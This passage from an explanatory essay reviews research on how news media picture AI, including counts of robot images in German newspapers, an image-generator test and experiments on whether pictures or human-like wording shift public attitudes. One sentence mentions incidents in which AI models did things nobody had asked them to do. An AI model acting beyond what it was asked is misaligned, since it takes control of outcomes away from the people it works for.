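The guide's remarks about real robots have dated more quickly. Dihal and Duarte wrote that a robot running on AI "tends not to look human at all". *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind was teaching robots to control their whole bodies "from feet to fingertips". The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

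If a factory put a humanoid robot to work, a photograph of the robot would be honest, specific and necessary for a story about it. Including the human workers would also meet the humanity criterion, and the photograph would then suit a story about whether those workers will keep their jobs. An editor who treated the list of eight elements as a blacklist would reject the photograph because it shows a machine in human form. The four criteria have lasted better than the list because they require the editor to consider what the technology can do now.

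Most of the advice on pictures therefore does not depend on the claims about AI. Editors have the same reason to keep an android off a story about hacking whether they think human extinction is likely or absurd. The advice against pictures of brains does need a new justification, because the objection that they exaggerate what machines can do gets weaker as the systems become more general. A safer objection is that readers learn nothing about the story from a glowing brain.

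The guide's argument that anthropomorphism hides the makers' responsibility also needs some adjustment. In the Anthropic incidents, people were responsible for the faulty set-up, but the models also did things nobody had asked them to do. A fair picture would show both, perhaps with engineers reading a log of the commands the model had run.

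## What studies show about published pictures and their effect on readers

The project and most of its critics assume that robots dominate the pictures in news stories about AI, but for a long time hardly anyone checked. In *The robot or the brain?*, a short outline of a research project, Lock called the evidence anecdotal and wrote that content analyses of AI pictures, which count what published pictures contain, "are lacking". A few teams have now done such analyses.

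### How often newspapers show robots

The most careful count is the German study of 818 pictures mentioned earlier, by a team in Karlsruhe. The team collected illustrated articles that mentioned AI in the headline or subtitle from six national quality newspapers and magazines, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Der Spiegel*. It compared 150 pictures from 2019 with 668 from the year starting in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Three trained coders recorded the objects in each picture. They agreed well, scoring at least 0.74 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

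People made up 44% of the recorded objects in 2019 and 45% in the later period. They were usually the scientists, managers or artists in the story. Robots fell from 16% of the objects to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%.

The 7% is a share of all the objects recorded, not of pictures. The team's *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024) told coders to record each type of object once per picture, so a photograph of three executives with two robots counts as one "human" and one "robot". Robots were recorded 67 times in the later period, which means they appeared in 67 of its 668 pictures, or 10%.

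The coders also judged what each picture was mainly meant to depict. They decided that this was AI itself in 37% of the pictures from 2019 and 23% of those from the later period. Most of the others showed people involved in the story. The robots look much more common when compared only with the pictures of AI itself. The first row of this table gives the team's percentages, and the other two rows are calculated from its totals.

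| Robots as a share of | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded objects | 16% | 7% |
| All pictures | About 23% | 10% |
| Pictures that depict AI itself | Up to about 63% | Up to about 44% |

The last row gives upper limits, because some of the robots may have stood beside a person in a picture that the coders classed as a portrait. Even so, the guide's complaint looks better founded here than it does from the 7%, because an editor who prints a photograph of a minister isn't trying to show AI. When editors did try, they may have used a robot more than four times in ten.

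The categories are also broader than their names suggest. The team reported that 97% of the later robots were humanoid "cyborgs", but the codebook includes robotic arms and artificial limbs in that group. It also counts body parts as "human", so a picture of a brain, one of the eight things the guide advises against, adds to the total for people. Pictures of body parts can't make up most of that total, since just over half of the later pictures showed people involved in the story. But the study is a poor test of how common glowing brains are, and it doesn't show how many pictures were blue because the team recorded objects rather than style.

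#### Did the robots fit the articles?

The team also looked for "image-to-text gaps", or mismatches between a picture and the subject of its article, and found no striking ones. It concluded that most pictures of robots appeared with articles on robotic subjects, but its own figures give little support to that conclusion.

The team worked out, for each kind of AI, how often robots appeared among the pictured objects. In the later period the share was highest, at 30%, for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward that engineers often use for robots. For generative AI, which includes ChatGPT and programs that make pictures, it was only 8%. But there were just ten entries for reinforcement learning and 446 for generative AI. That works out at three robots for reinforcement learning and 37 for generative AI, out of 72 in all. (The entries outnumber the pictures, so some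 pictures must count more than once.)

Stories on generative AI seldom used a picture of a robot, but about half of the robot pictures that readers saw appeared with these stories. Some of the stories may also have discussed robots. Still, the kind of mismatch between picture and subject that the guide's specificity criterion is meant to prevent had not disappeared.

#### Why robots became rarer

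The project could have contributed to the decline, since the library opened between the two periods and the guide came out two months into the second. But the study can't show whether it did, because the team had no comparable group of newspapers that had never heard of the project and didn't trace why editors chose their pictures.

The team suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT gave journalists something else to show. ChatGPT itself and computer chips were the most common computer objects in the later pictures, at 19% each. A change of subject probably doesn't fully explain the decline in robots, because they also became rarer in pictures for articles about AI in general, falling from 19% of the entries to 11%. However, those percentages are based on only 10 and 20 robots, and 2019 may have been unusual because the German government had made AI the theme of its annual science campaign.

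The six serious print titles also don't represent the press as a whole. The team left out tabloids because it found too few illustrated articles on AI in them. A printed story can run without a picture, but a news website usually needs one for every story, to show on its home page and when readers share the link. Websites therefore probably use more stock images, including more pictures of robots.

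### Other counts of news pictures

Robots were the most common type of picture in a study of web news about AI, and they became more common between 2015 and 2019, according to the Karlsruhe team's summary. For the study, *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) took pictures from AITopics, a website that gathers news about AI. They used an image-recognition program to turn each picture into a set of numbers and a second program to sort the pictures into ten groups by similarity, then interpreted the groups.

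This contradicts the German results less than it first appears to. The rise that Zhai and colleagues found ended in 2019, when the German count began, so robots could have become more common until then and less common after ChatGPT. The methods also differ. Software that groups pictures by appearance may put a portrait of a scientist with a robot among the robots, while the German coders would have recorded both the scientist and the robot.

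Kong (2019), in *Artificial intelligence in news photographs*, compared American and Chinese newspapers and, like the Karlsruhe team, found that most pictures showed people. According to that team, people appeared in 72% of the pictures from *The New York Times* and 85% of those from *China Daily*. The comparable German figure for 2022/23, recalculated as a share of pictures, is about 68%. Photographs that showed AI itself again typically depicted it as a humanoid robot. Kong advised journalists to highlight the role of people and not focus only on AI, which is close to the guide's humanity criterion.

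Robots may also have lasted longer in some kinds of story than in others. In *Robots and Code*, Krause (2024) examined articles on the dangers of AI that German quality media published between January and September 2024, and reports that robots, androids and code were still used to illustrate them. Krause picked the articles, so they can't show how common the clichés were. The result is compatible with the Karlsruhe figures, because robots could become rare in the business pages and remain a standard illustration for stories about AI's dangers.

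### A test of an image generator

Stock databases and image generators offer far more robots than German newspapers print. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* describes a test of Stable Diffusion, then a new program that turned written descriptions into pictures. The testers made 20 pictures from each of four prompts: "artificial intelligence", the same words with "in healthcare" or "in science" added, and a request for a news article's cover image. Over 90% of the pictures contained humanoid figures. Only one of the 20 healthcare pictures was even remotely related to healthcare, and the result for science was the same.

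For comparison, the testers searched the stock site Shutterstock for "artificial intelligence" and found humanoids or robots in 11 of the first 20 results. They suggest that the generator amplified the cliché. Like Mustaklem, they point to the training data, which included so many stock pictures that such tools sometimes reproduced the stock sites' watermarks.

The prompt "machine learning" produced no robots, but most of the results were unusable. The testers got suitable pictures when they described a scene instead of naming the technology, for instance by asking for a doctor looking at a medical scan on a computer. The guide's advice to start from the subject of the story therefore also worked for prompting an image generator.

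Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, so the 90% figure can't be taken as a rate for current generators. Duarte's later complaint about orange robots suggests that the pattern continued after that version, but her complaint is an impression, and the result still depends on what people ask for.

More than half of the pictures on a page of Shutterstock search results showed humanoids or robots, compared with about a tenth of the later pictures in the German sample. The two figures come from different countries and use slightly different definitions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a search page is a poor guide to what newspaper readers see.

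### Do the pictures change what people think?

To find out whether pictures affect readers, researchers have to show different pictures to similar people and compare the results. Most research on attitudes to AI doesn't do this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used experiments within surveys. In one survey cited by the blog AI Snake Oil, 25% of the British public defined AI as robots. The blog attributes this "no doubt in part" to the media, but the survey can't show the cause, and neither can the research that the guide cites.

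In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran an experiment on pictures of AI as part of an online survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021).

Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of four groups. The first group read nothing more. The second read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and the third that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The fourth group read both statements. The statements are examples of framing, which means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out more than others.

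A separate random draw decided which pictures each person saw:

- no picture;
- two virtual assistants, shown by a photograph of an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri;
- two real personal robots with a mildly human look;
- menacing AIs from films, namely the Skynet logo with a Terminator robot, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series.

Four texts and four picture conditions made 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each. Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, paying for research on it with public money, and banning it. The researchers reversed the scale for the question about a ban and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

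#### Pictures alone and pictures with text

The pictures by themselves had no significant effect on people's scores (p = .25). If pictures made no difference, chance would still produce differences at least this large about one time in four, and researchers usually want a p-value below .05. The pictures accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in scores (partial eta squared = .002), after allowing for the texts and their combinations with the pictures.

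The text mattered slightly more than the pictures. People who read about progress averaged 2.59, against 2.41 for those who read about danger. This difference of 0.18 was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who got no extra text, whose average was 2.50. The picture groups were about as big as the text groups, so if pictures had an average effect much larger than 0.18, the experiment would probably have detected it.

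Text and picture did have a small combined effect (p = .01, partial eta squared = .01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the virtual assistants with the text on progress, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film AIs with the text on danger. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI need a text with a similar message to tell what a picture implies.

The two groups also read opposite texts, so the gap of 0.48 between them does not measure the effect of the pictures alone. These groups also had the highest and lowest of 16 averages. With groups of this size and answers this varied, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 even if every combination had the same true effect. They did come from the combinations that the researchers' theory predicts, which makes pure luck less likely. But the result supports only the modest claim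 that a frightening picture may reinforce a frightening text.

#### What this means for the guide

In the experiment, briefly seeing an image of the Terminator did not, on average, make people more negative about AI. This is evidence against a simple version of the guide's claim that stock images "strongly influence" how non-experts think.

The study leaves most of the guide's argument untested, however, because it measured support and not understanding. Someone could wrongly believe that every AI system has a metal body and still want the government to fund more of them. Dihal and Duarte also think that robots can inspire too much trust as well as too much fear. If the pictures made some people more trusting and others more fearful, average support could stay the same.

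The library had not opened yet, so none of the pictures came from it either. The photograph of the Echo Dot comes closest to what the guide recommends, since it shows a real product that uses AI. But none of the pictures in the experiment showed data labellers, circuit boards seen under a microscope or wheat fields.

The setting was also artificial, because people saw the pictures once, in a survey, and answered straight away. Everyone had just read a definition that referred to computers "being able to think for themselves", so even the group that saw no picture had already met AI in human terms. That could have reduced the effect of the robot pictures. In March 2020 few of the participants could have used anything like ChatGPT, so people today may have firmer opinions, which would presumably be harder to change with a picture.

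Pictures can affect attitudes to subjects other than AI. Bingaman and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which pictures of solar panels influenced attitudes to climate change. But a solar panel is an obvious solution to a problem, whereas a friendly robot could seem helpful to one person and creepy to another.

### Does human-like wording matter?

A newer experiment tested language that describes AI as if it were a person, the verbal counterpart of the robot picture. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, recruited online between January and May 2026.

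Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others about the systems that recommend films and products. Each set of excerpts had a human-like version and a plain version with the same content. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version used "the mechanisms behind them" instead.

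The wording made little or no difference. For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which concerned whether AI will match human teachers.

Better Images of AI argues in its guide that pictures of sentient robots "mask the accountability" of the people who develop the technology. Hou and colleagues described harms involving AI and asked participants to rank the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI system. Participants who had read that AI thinks and decides did not shift blame towards the AI system. If pages of such language have no visible effect on blame, a single picture of a robot seems less likely to have one.

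A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts that warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and some of their views changed considerably. The researchers measured this with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. People became more negative about AI's effect on society, with a factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37, but that result is less secure because the questions on testing were different before and after the reading.

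The method could therefore detect a change of opinion on at least some questions, but it may not have been sensitive enough on others. Even the warnings produced no clear evidence of a change in whether people expect humans to lose control of AI, and they barely changed the ranking of users and developers. A null result on those questions is thus weaker evidence that wording has no effect than a null result on the question about AI's effect on society.

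The experiment also tested words rather than pictures. Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which makes sense for a study of language but leaves out the readers the project has most reason to worry about, those who scroll past a story and may see only the headline and the picture of a robot. The researchers add that repeated exposure could have effects that a single session misses.

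### The missing experiment

No known experiment has used the library's pictures or measured how different pictures affect people's understanding of AI. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because better understanding is the benefit claimed in the guide.

A basic study of how these pictures affect readers would be cheap. Researchers could give people the same article about a chatbot, illustrated with a robot, a picture from the Better Images of AI library, an ordinary photograph of someone at a computer, or no picture. They could then ask whether the system has a body, what it can do without a person's help and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Some participants should see only the headline and picture, as many readers do. Including the ordinary photograph would show whether the library's pictures have any effect that a picture from a commercial database doesn't.

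A single picture might still be too little to have an effect, since most adults have seen film robots for decades. To test the project's claim about the steady repetition of such pictures, researchers would have to vary what the same people see over weeks or months and question them again some time after the last picture.
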